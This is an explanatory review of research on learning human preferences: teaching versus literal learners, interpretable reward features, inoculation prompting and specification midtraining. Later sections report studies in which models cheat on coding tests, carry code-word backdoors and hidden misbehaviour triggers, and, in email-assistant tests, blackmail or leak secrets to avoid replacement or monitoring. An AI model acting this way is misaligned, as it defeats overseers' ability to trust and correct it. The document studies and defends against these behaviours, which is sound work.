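The proof has three steps. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as any other, because it is defined as the best response to such a person. When the robot takes people literally, teaching works at least as well as acting literally, because the lessons are designed for that robot. When the person acts literally, a robot that takes them literally is the best response by definition. The proof doesn't settle which robot to build, because that also depends on how many people teach and how well they do it.

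Milli and Dragan tested a literal robot and a pedagogic robot on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment. The literal robot modeled people as tending to choose moves that lead to more points, with some random error. The pedagogic robot modeled them as also valuing moves that strengthened a literal robot's belief in the true reward. Each robot then inferred which of the eight reward functions the person had been given.

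As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot, which expects people to teach, did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot had been more accurate, as the theory predicts.

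Part of the explanation is that people don't all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at that level, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

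A more realistic model of people did not solve the problem. The researchers found that a blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend was no better at guessing the reward. They also showed that a model can predict behaviour better yet be less useful for inferring the objective behind it.

The proof uses two objectives, A and B, and three kinds of behaviour. One kind occurs only under A and another only under B, so either one identifies the objective. The third is ambiguous because it occurs under both, but it appears once under A and twice under B in the data, so it is evidence for B. The first of two models predicts all nine observations four times as well as the second, mostly because it has the right frequency for the unambiguous behaviour. But it treats the ambiguous behaviour as equally likely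 under A and B, so it can't use that behaviour to tell them apart. The second model has the wrong overall frequencies but correctly assigns B a higher probability when the ambiguous behaviour occurs. It gives the true objectives a combined probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the first model.

A developer who fits preference models to human choices and picks the one that best predicts those choices may end up with a learner that is worse at working out what people want. The developer can avoid this by calibrating the models against known rewards and scoring each one on how well it recovers those rewards.

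Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate models of teachers. A simple learner that takes people literally may do better overall if people can predict how it will interpret them. The training in partial return similarly taught people to respond in a way that suited a simple learner, though its results depended on asking the right questions.

The theory also assumes that the teacher and the learner have the same goal, but teachers sometimes have other aims. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

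### When people know an AI is learning from them

People may teach without being asked. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from other people and half from an AI. About half the participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. This group rejected significantly more unfair offers (those giving them $3 or less) than the control group did, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more. Whether a proposal came from a person or the AI made no significant difference.

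Self-interest is unlikely to fully explain why these participants rejected more unfair offers. They could have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, but in a second experiment, people who trained an AI that only others would meet also rejected more unfair offers.

Rejecting an offer cost people very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. The people training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder in every round, which the control group did not. Some may have acted more fairly because they felt watched, rather than because they were thinking about what the AI would learn.

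*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour in this way. They continued to reject unfair offers after their choices had stopped training the AI. Kool suggested in a Washington University in St. Louis news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future at all. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, and the set-up may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

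A learner that takes these rejections literally will overestimate how much money people give up for fairness when no AI is learning from their choices. That is a mistake if the AI has to predict which offers customers will accept, but it may not be if the AI will make offers itself, because a rejection meant as a lesson could be better evidence of what people want the AI to do than an ordinary choice. Developers therefore need to decide whether they want to know what people do or what people think an AI should do, and tell the teachers which one they want.

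A similar problem could arise with comparisons of text. An annotator who finds a long answer more useful might still pick the short one to discourage padding. The learner would then underestimate how useful the long answer was. If several annotators tried to correct the same fault, the model could end up with the opposite one. The ultimatum experiments don't show how common this is among annotators, who judge many more items than the participants did and have less reason to see any one choice as a lesson.

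### Does training teachers change what they want?

Training teachers may change the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to leave people's underlying reward function alone and change only how people use it when they answer. Their experiments can't confirm that they succeeded, because participants used a reward function the researchers had assigned rather than their own preferences.

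Training people is most harmless when it changes only how they express themselves. A person can answer "Which path has the higher score so far?" without coming to believe that the score so far is what matters. If the learner takes into account which question people answered, it can interpret their answers correctly.

Training can also replace people's judgment with a rule they don't fully accept. Participants trained to prefer the path with the higher score so far (partial return) rated how often they agreed with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret rated their own rule 6.3. This disagreement does no harm in a game with known points, because the score is correct whether or not people like the rule. But if annotators follow a guideline they think misjudges an essay, their labels will reflect the guideline author's view of good writing. That may be what a company wants when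 it hires people to apply its policy, but it defeats the purpose if the company is trying to find out what readers value.

The hardest case is when training an AI changes the preferences of the people doing it. The people who kept rejecting unfair offers after they had stopped training the AI may have formed a habit, or they may have come to care more about fairness, and their choices would look the same either way. Someone who spends months judging answers by a rule could also come to prefer answers that follow it, and would then say that the training matched their preferences perfectly.

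Researchers could test for this by asking people to judge cases they care about, once before training, once straight afterwards and once some weeks later, and comparing them with a control group that receives no training. Each time, they could ask for both a verdict under the taught rule and the person's own preference. If only the verdicts under the rule changed, the training would have altered how people answer. If their own preferences also moved towards the rule, a reward model trained on the later answers would have learned preferences that the training had helped to create.

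## Showing people what the model has learned

A developer can show people what the model has learned from their answers, instead of training them to answer differently. The software describes the model's current inference in words, the person checks it for mistakes, and any correction updates the reward model.

In the accuracy-and-length example, the labels show that the accuracy weight a and the length weight b add up to about 3, but not how to divide that total. Many learners penalize large weights, so they split it evenly, with a = b = 1.5. Such a learner gives a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one the same score, so it can't predict which one people prefer.

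A teacher who notices the model behaving badly could label more pairs, but could only look for useful ones after working out that length was the problem. If a screen lists "You value accuracy" and "You value long answers", the teacher can see the problem and delete the second statement. Recognising a wrong statement is also easier than writing a reason from scratch.

All of this depends on the description being *faithful*, meaning it matches what drives the model's scores. If it doesn't, deleting a statement may fix nothing and leave the teacher believing the problem is solved.

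### Turning weights into sentences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built this kind of loop and tried it with real people. Their preference model represents each option, such as a film, as a list of 4,096 numbers, none of which has a name. The method looks for readable features in those numbers:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons why someone might choose each one.
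2. It merges the reasons into themes, and the themes into about ten features, such as emotional depth or action intensity.
3. For each feature, it compares many pairs of options and says which has more of it. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these verdicts into a score for every option.
4. A regression finds the weighted combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those scores.

The preference model then uses only the named features, so it has ten weights to learn.

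After each choice, the software shows three statements about features on which the two options differed strongly. Someone who picks a quiet drama over a war film might see "You aren't into action intensity". In one version of the experiment, people kept or deleted each statement. In another, they could change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software averages the responses for each feature, rescales them to match the size of the weights learned from choices alone, and uses the results as targets in a second fit:

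total loss = loss on the choices + (λ/2) × sum of (weight²) + (μ/2) × sum of (weight − target)²

The setting μ controls how strongly the edits influence the learner. Suppose the teacher in the accuracy-and-length example keeps the statement about accuracy and deletes the one about length. The targets become about 2.1 for accuracy and 0 for length. With plenty of labels and the settings from one of the experiments, the learner arrives at a = 2.6 and b = 0.4, and it now gives the short accurate answer an 89% chance of beating the long inaccurate one. Length keeps some weight because the two weights must still add up to 3 to fit the labels.

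The software derives each statement from the difference between the two options in a single choice, so the statements describe less than they seem to. People were correcting only what that choice appeared to show. They saw a profile based on the fitted weights only at the end, when they could no longer edit it.

### What the edits changed

The researchers ran one study on everyday moral dilemmas with 450 people and another on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and about two-thirds of them also edited statements. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model to 19 of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this until each of the 20 had been left out once.

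The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The software used the "live" settings during the study. The "tuned" settings were chosen afterwards using other participants' data. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Dilemmas, live | Dilemmas, tuned | Films, live | Films, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features against random directions | +7.3 | +8.1 | +4.6 | +6.8 |
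| Keep-or-delete edits against no edits | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.1* | −0.7* |
| Five-level edits against no edits | +1.1* | +2.3 | +0.5* | +2.6 |

Named features did much better than ten random directions, a weak baseline. The researchers also tried principal components analysis, a standard way of compressing data that produces no names. It did about as well as the named features on films and worse on dilemmas. On films, then, the names made the model readable but left its accuracy about the same.

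The edits added less than the features did, and with the live settings only one of the four gains was significant. The software had given the edits too much weight. Edits helped most when the learner had only a few choices to learn from, and their advantage shrank as choices accumulated.

For both kinds of edit and both subjects, people preferred the profile that used their edits and rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. This was true even of keep-or-delete edits on films, which did not improve accuracy. The profile may have appealed to people because it repeated statements they had already approved. A developer therefore can't use people's approval of a description as proof that the model has improved.

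People judged three statements after each of 20 choices, which added 60 judgments. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report how long the edits took, but whole sessions took a median of 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films. The baseline was the same 20 choices without edits, so the study can't show whether people would have done better if they had used the editing time to make more choices.

The descriptions are faithful in one respect by design, because the model can use only the named features. But "emotional depth" may not mean the same thing in the model as it does to a viewer. To check this, the researchers compared each feature's direction with the average difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring options. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, similarity was between 0.56 and 0.70 for the film features and between 0.72 and 0.83 for the dilemma features. Both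 sides of this comparison rely on the same language model's scores, so it can't be used to tell whether people would have scored the options differently.

No one has tested the method with people on chatbot answers. The researchers generated 15 features from a set of 50 answers, but these captured only 6% of the variation between answers. The features include conciseness, structure and formality but not accuracy, probably because the researchers prompted for tastes and discouraged judgments of quality. A teacher using this list therefore couldn't tell the learner that accuracy matters.

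### Describing a whole dataset

A developer who has tens of thousands of labels from strangers needs a description of what the labels reward overall, rather than statements to edit one person at a time. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) had language models describe the kind of person who would prefer each answer in a public dataset. Words such as "meticulous" were typical of the descriptions for chosen answers, and "concise" and "to-the-point" were typical of those for rejected answers. This revealed a preference for detail that nobody had asked about. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses a set of preferences into a short list of written principles.

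Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between answers:

1. The software converts both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active parts, expresses each difference in terms of 32 features. About four are active for a typical pair.
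3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first three steps need no labels, so a developer can see which qualities differ within a set of pairs before paying anyone to judge the pairs.

This method would fail on the accuracy-and-length example. If the two qualities always occur together, nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to separate them, and GPT-5 could name the combined feature after either one. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

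To test each feature's description, the researchers had a second AI model read 300 new pairs of answers and choose the answer in each that matched the description better. They kept only descriptions for which the model's choices correlated significantly with the feature. Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so a third of what the reward model had learned remained undescribed. The researchers also compared the features with reasons annotators wrote. An AI judge matched the reason to at least one active feature in 60% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random.

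The table shows some of the preferences that developers might not want a model to learn.

| Source of the labels | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where visitors vote on chatbot answers | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Has headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
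| Community Alignment, a set built around differing values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

Some preference datasets conflict with each other. Annotators for Anthropic's data tended to reject answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters often favoured such answers over refusals. Developers who mix such datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

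### Correcting the labels

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the modified data. Its score on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's scores on other abilities did not measurably change.

So the correction carried over to new cases, although the model still got most of the safety questions wrong. The researchers didn't use it to train a language model, and didn't ask any of the voters to reconsider. Those voters may well have meant to pick the unsafe answers, and if they did, reversing their labels replaces their wishes with the developer's.

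Reversing labels can also backfire when the description is accurate but the assumed explanation is wrong. When researchers read the examples behind the Community Alignment result, they found that answers were bringing up sustainability where it was irrelevant. Hostility to sustainability seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. A developer who reversed those labels would reward the irrelevant remarks. Adding prompts where sustainability does matter would be safer, because the model could then learn to tell relevant mentions from irrelevant ones.

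A description that fits a group may not fit every person in it. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Letting the model learn this one preference separately for each person slightly improved its predictions on that person's other conversations.

### Testing a description by changing the answer

Movva and colleagues say that their features are correlations. In data where the more accurate answer is always the longer one, a reward model could favour length alone, and the description "prefers accurate answers" would still fit every case.

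Looking inside a model still leaves doubt about what it has learned. *SparseRM* (2025) identified the ten most prominent internal features behind a preference for truthful answers in one of Google's Gemma models, and took their labels from a public catalogue. It counted four of them as directly related to judging correctness. The other six may be poorly labelled, or the model may be relying partly on something other than truth.

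An experiment gives stronger evidence. To find out whether a reward model favours length, someone can pad the short inaccurate answer without fixing its error, trim the long accurate one without losing any facts, and see whether the scores move. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, automated this test:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads two answers, knows which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes reasons, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity".
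2. A second language model makes the smallest edit it can to add the feature to the lower-scoring answer, and another to remove it from the higher-scoring one.
3. The reward model scores both edited answers. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
4. DPO trains the explainer to favour explanations that passed over ones that failed.

The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. They also had an AI judge, without access to the scores, pick the answer that better fitted each explanation. The table compares GPT-4o with a much smaller explainer trained this way.

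| Reward model | Passed both edits, GPT-4o | Passed both edits, trained explainer | Pointed to the higher-scoring answer, GPT-4o | Pointed to the higher-scoring answer, trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 41.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 42.9% | 76.9% | 86.8% |

Training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one edit. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both. For FsfairX, the figures imply that at least around 43% of the explanations failed an edit even though they pointed to the right answer and would have looked convincing to anyone who only read them.

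The last two columns are a weaker test than ordinary prediction, because the explainer had already seen which answer scored higher in the same pair. A stricter test would use explanations from some pairs to predict the reward model's scores on others.

Passing both edits isn't conclusive either, because any movement in the right direction counts, even if removing a feature lowers the score only from 4.6 to 4.3. Edits can also change more than the feature being tested. In one example, the user asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the better answer scored higher because it responds directly. When the second model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the worse answer, that answer's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the worse answer had contained a muddled sentence about cattle having wings, so the reward model may have been responding to the clear correction rather than to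 directness.

He and colleagues then used the explanations to repair the reward models. They took the pairs where a reward model disagreed with people, kept the explanations that passed both edits, and had GPT-5.5 group these into suspect features. This produced six features for RM-Mistral, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of confidence. They had GPT-4o add the features to answers that people had rejected, then trained each reward model on equal numbers of altered and ordinary pairs.

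Training with the altered pairs raised FsfairX from 70.2% to 77.8% and RM-Mistral from 70.2% to 78.7% on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features can fool a reward model. Training on the same total number of ordinary pairs instead raised them to 74.8% and 76.2%, so extra data accounted for more than half of each gain. Skywork gained only one point, from 76.9%. On a second test of bias, the altered pairs accounted for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. General judging ability changed by no more than two points for any of the three models.

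No person made or approved these corrections, although existing human labels helped identify the suspect features. Whether a feature is a flaw depends on what people want. A made-up confidence figure misleads readers, but a patient considering a treatment may need to know how sure the answer is, and a reward model trained against statements of confidence could penalize honest ones. An annotator could review six suspect features in only a few minutes and say when each one is welcome before the developer trains against it.

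## Written text that tells the model how to read its training examples

A developer who knows that a dataset favours padded answers can relabel the examples or collect new ones, but it is often cheaper to keep the examples and add text that changes what the model learns from them.

Suppose the example answers are all accurate and all long, as in the accuracy-and-length problem. The developer might name the flaw by putting "Write a long answer" before every training example, then drop the instruction after training, so that training is less likely to make the model long-winded in general. Or the developer might state the purpose of the examples by first training the model on documents explaining that it should give correct information as briefly as the question allows.

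Both methods require little work from a human teacher, who writes a sentence for one and a document for the other. But the experiments so far have used example answers for the model to imitate or tasks that software can grade, rather than human comparisons, and AI models did much of the scoring.

### Asking for the flaw on purpose

Naming the flaw is called *inoculation prompting*. Two groups introduced it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

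In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and kept them in ordinary chat. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Without that prompt, the newly trained model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt described the capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in normal type.

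The proposed explanation is that the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less left to learn. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers, and it pushes harder when that probability is low. In a simplified model where one number controls the choice of language, and p is the current probability of Spanish,

push towards Spanish = 1 − p

If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, it cuts the push (1 − p) from 0.99 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong.

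In a further experiment that supports this account, Tan and colleagues taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" answers in capital letters. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, even though it doesn't mention Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capital letters, and nobody has explained why.

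The main practical target was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow fault starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause this: insecure code, cheating on graded tasks, and eccentric tastes in art and music. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three. The models still wrote insecure code, because the prompt targeted malice in general. A developer who also wanted secure code would need a different prompt or better examples.

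In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused more on whether the model still learns the useful part of its training. They used four tasks and smaller models. Their main baseline was a model trained as usual and warned only at test time, for example with an instruction to write a general solution.

| Task and model | Wanted lesson | Unwanted lesson | Effect of inoculation |
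|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems (Qwen-2-7B) | Writing Python | Passing only the visible test | All four prompts beat the baseline, and two beat the untrained model |
| Restaurant reviews (Llama 3 8B) | Scoring how positive a review is | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors (Gemma 2B) | Solving the problem | Agreeing with the user | Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
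| Replies to Reddit posts (Qwen-2-7B) | Being persuasive | Being rude | Four of five prompts reduced rudeness, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

The coding result is striking because every training answer cheated. The model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

The restaurant task is the most similar to the accuracy-and-length problem. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score and every other review had a low one, and the researchers reversed this pattern for the test. The prompts that worked told the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher. Prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse.

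Small changes in wording can matter a lot. On the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did not. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying prompts on the model before training and picking the one that draws out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt drew out correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 with how well it later inoculated the model. In the fifth case, the model didn't follow such instructions at all before training, so the test couldn't rank the prompts.

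As a side effect, two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Early tests also suggested that inoculation weakens as training goes on.

Suppressing a fault is also easier than replacing it with the right behaviour. A model that stops agreeing with a false answer still has to reject it and give the correct one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely made such corrections on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to stop models from learning shortcuts.

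### Does the meaning of the prompt matter?

Some of these results could have a less flattering explanation. A model that sees the same sentence in every training example may learn to do what it was taught only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence would then suppress both the wanted and the unwanted behavior, regardless of what the sentence said.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested for this effect by repeating and extending seven set-ups from the two original papers, using weaker models. They put irrelevant facts in front of the training examples, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In most of the set-ups, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of what the model had learned, and in a few experiments it worked as well as a real inoculation prompt. On the Spanish-and-capitals task, however,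 irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more widely.

Real inoculation prompts often also suppressed what the model was supposed to learn. Using thousands of rephrasings of the prompt may help, because the model can't tie its behaviour to one fixed sentence. In a test where the model was supposed to learn French but not playfulness, the rephrasings restored most of the French with only a slight rise in playfulness. But with the dataset about cheating on graded tasks, they removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment.

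Some prompts may also work because they leave the model nothing to learn. If the prompt asks for exactly what the examples contain, the model can already produce them, and training changes it little. In the insecure-code experiment, the prompt describing general misalignment failed. The one that worked asked for insecure code directly, so it may have worked for this reason.

Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, so individual results may be due to chance. They still think inoculation is genuine when it works well. Both original papers support this, since unrelated prompts did much worse than relevant ones. But a developer who measures only the drop in bad behaviour could mistake a model that has learned very little for one that has learned selectively.

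### When the unwanted lesson comes back

An inoculated model can still learn the unwanted behaviour and show it only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. Removing the prompt suppressed the broad misbehaviour in standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Those prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

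In another experiment, researchers added 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography to about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual format. After normal fine-tuning, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most of the ten runs, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the researchers put the prompt back. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when prompted with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Models trained with a different inoculation prompt showed the behaviour again only when prompted with very similar wording, so the size of the risk depends on the prompt.

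Developers can't easily predict which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the internal state that each prompt produced in a model with the model's state during inoculated training. The more similar the two states were, the more strongly the behaviour returned, and their similarity was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The experiment covered two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. The correlation doesn't establish that the internal state causes the behaviour.

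Other common remedies can also leave hidden triggers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in the standard test, compared with 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers like code. A developer who decides against inoculation therefore still has to look for these triggers.

The problem may be smaller when a model learns from its own output, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false trivia answers and honest help with everything else. When a different model had written the false answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time under the training prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and harmless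 or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned replies. Training on its own output also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

### From artificial datasets to production training

Both 2025 papers used only fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so an instruction to cheat changes what the model does as well as what it learns from the result. The instruction can make cheating start sooner.

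Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on other tasks. One evaluation checked whether an email assistant would use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and another whether a trading assistant would frame a colleague. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Each condition had five runs.

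There is less evidence from production models. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the post-training of its frontier models. They cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there. Jose and Stastny obtained the same result with openly available tools, but they note that the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. The finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues doesn't rule out the kind of hidden triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found in smaller experiments.

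A more basic limit of inoculation is that someone has to know about a flaw before they can write a prompt that asks for it. A rough description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret code word appeared, and largely prevented this with a prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without giving the word. But the writer of that prompt still had to suspect that there was a code word. Tools that describe what a dataset rewards could suggest flaws to mention in the prompt, although they would miss any that no description captures.

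### Teaching the purpose before the examples

A developer who can't list the flaws in a set of training examples may still be able to say what the examples are for. Some AI companies publish a *specification* or *constitution*, a document that sets out how their models should behave and often why. This text is meant to change what the model learns from its examples, whereas a rubric scores answers the model has already written.

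Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text, and fine-tuning on example conversations:

1. The developer writes a specification that includes the reasons behind the wanted behaviour.
2. Software generates a large and varied set of documents that discuss it.
3. The model trains on those documents in the same way as it trained on ordinary text.
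4. The developer fine-tunes the model on conversations that follow the specification.

The first experiment tests whether models can learn different lessons from the same examples. The examples expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have those tastes because they like affordable things or because they like American things. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B first trained on documents that attributed the tastes to affordability, and another trained on documents that attributed them to American values. Both then trained on the same conversations about cheese.

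The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on the documents and general conversations, without the cheese examples. Those copies showed the values less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the result. The researchers trained four copies for each condition.

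The second experiment used a more serious test. The model worked as a company's email assistant, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The example conversations were short and did not include this kind of temptation. The specification explained why a desire for self-preservation can distort a model's judgment.

With both documents and examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning but without the documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. However, with enough examples containing reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful actions fell almost to zero without the documents, and the test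 was then too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one explained the reasons behind them, and one added detailed sub-rules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. They also made the models less likely to misuse a safety rule to justify harm, as the table shows.

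| Specification | Misused a rule, Qwen2.5 | Misused a rule, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

The equal lengths make it unlikely that reasons helped merely by adding text. The comparison used only one set of rules and one kind of scenario, so it doesn't show that reasons beat detailed rules in general.

A follow-up, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tried a similar procedure on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. It reports that fine-tuning on conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations.

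### Reciting a specification without following it

A model that has read thousands of documents about a principle can usually explain and defend it. Jose and Stastny tested whether the principle also affects what the model learns later. They wanted to give the model the message of an inoculation prompt in advance, which would help developers who can't control the prompts in later training.

The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting cheating on coding tests as a legitimate way to help developers find and fix weak tests. After training on them, Llama-3.3-70B stated this view when asked directly, applied it to related problems, and maintained it in debates and under hostile prompts. It also judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

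The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning as before, without an inoculation prompt. If the model had learned the documents' message, learning to cheat should no longer have made it misaligned. Instead, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents alone had already worsened behaviour on the blackmail test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

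Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. To check whether documents can create a new link, they wrote about 19,000 saying that models that cheat judge moral questions by consequences. A model that was trained on them and then learned to cheat reasoned about consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

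This would also explain the cheese experiment, since models have no strong prior belief about why someone likes cream cheese. The documents may work less well for qualities that a model already associates with each other. If a model has learned in pretraining that thorough answers are long, documents that contradict this may change what it writes about length more than how long its answers are, though nobody has tested this.

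Other results also suggest that the effects can be shallow. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a 2026 OpenAI study, examined training on documents about well-behaved AI. According to Jose and Stastny, the benefits appeared in tests that resembled the documents but often vanished in more realistic tests or after further training. They also cite Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), who found that adding documents to fine-tuning on a constitution brought no improvement and left more context-dependent misbehaviour.

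The email-assistant results remain the best evidence that a specification can change what a model does as well as what it says, because that test measured the models' actions. Its fine-tuning examples also followed the specification, whereas Jose and Stastny's later training rewarded cheating and relied on the documents to limit the damage. Their study used one model, one set of tasks and 200 million tokens (word fragments) of documents, far less text than in pretraining. They suggest that companies' larger-scale training with constitutions may work better. A developer can test whether a specification changes behaviour by training a copy of the model on examples that fit two objectives and observing which one it pursues in new situations. Asking the model about the specification would not have revealed the failure in Jose and Stastny's study.
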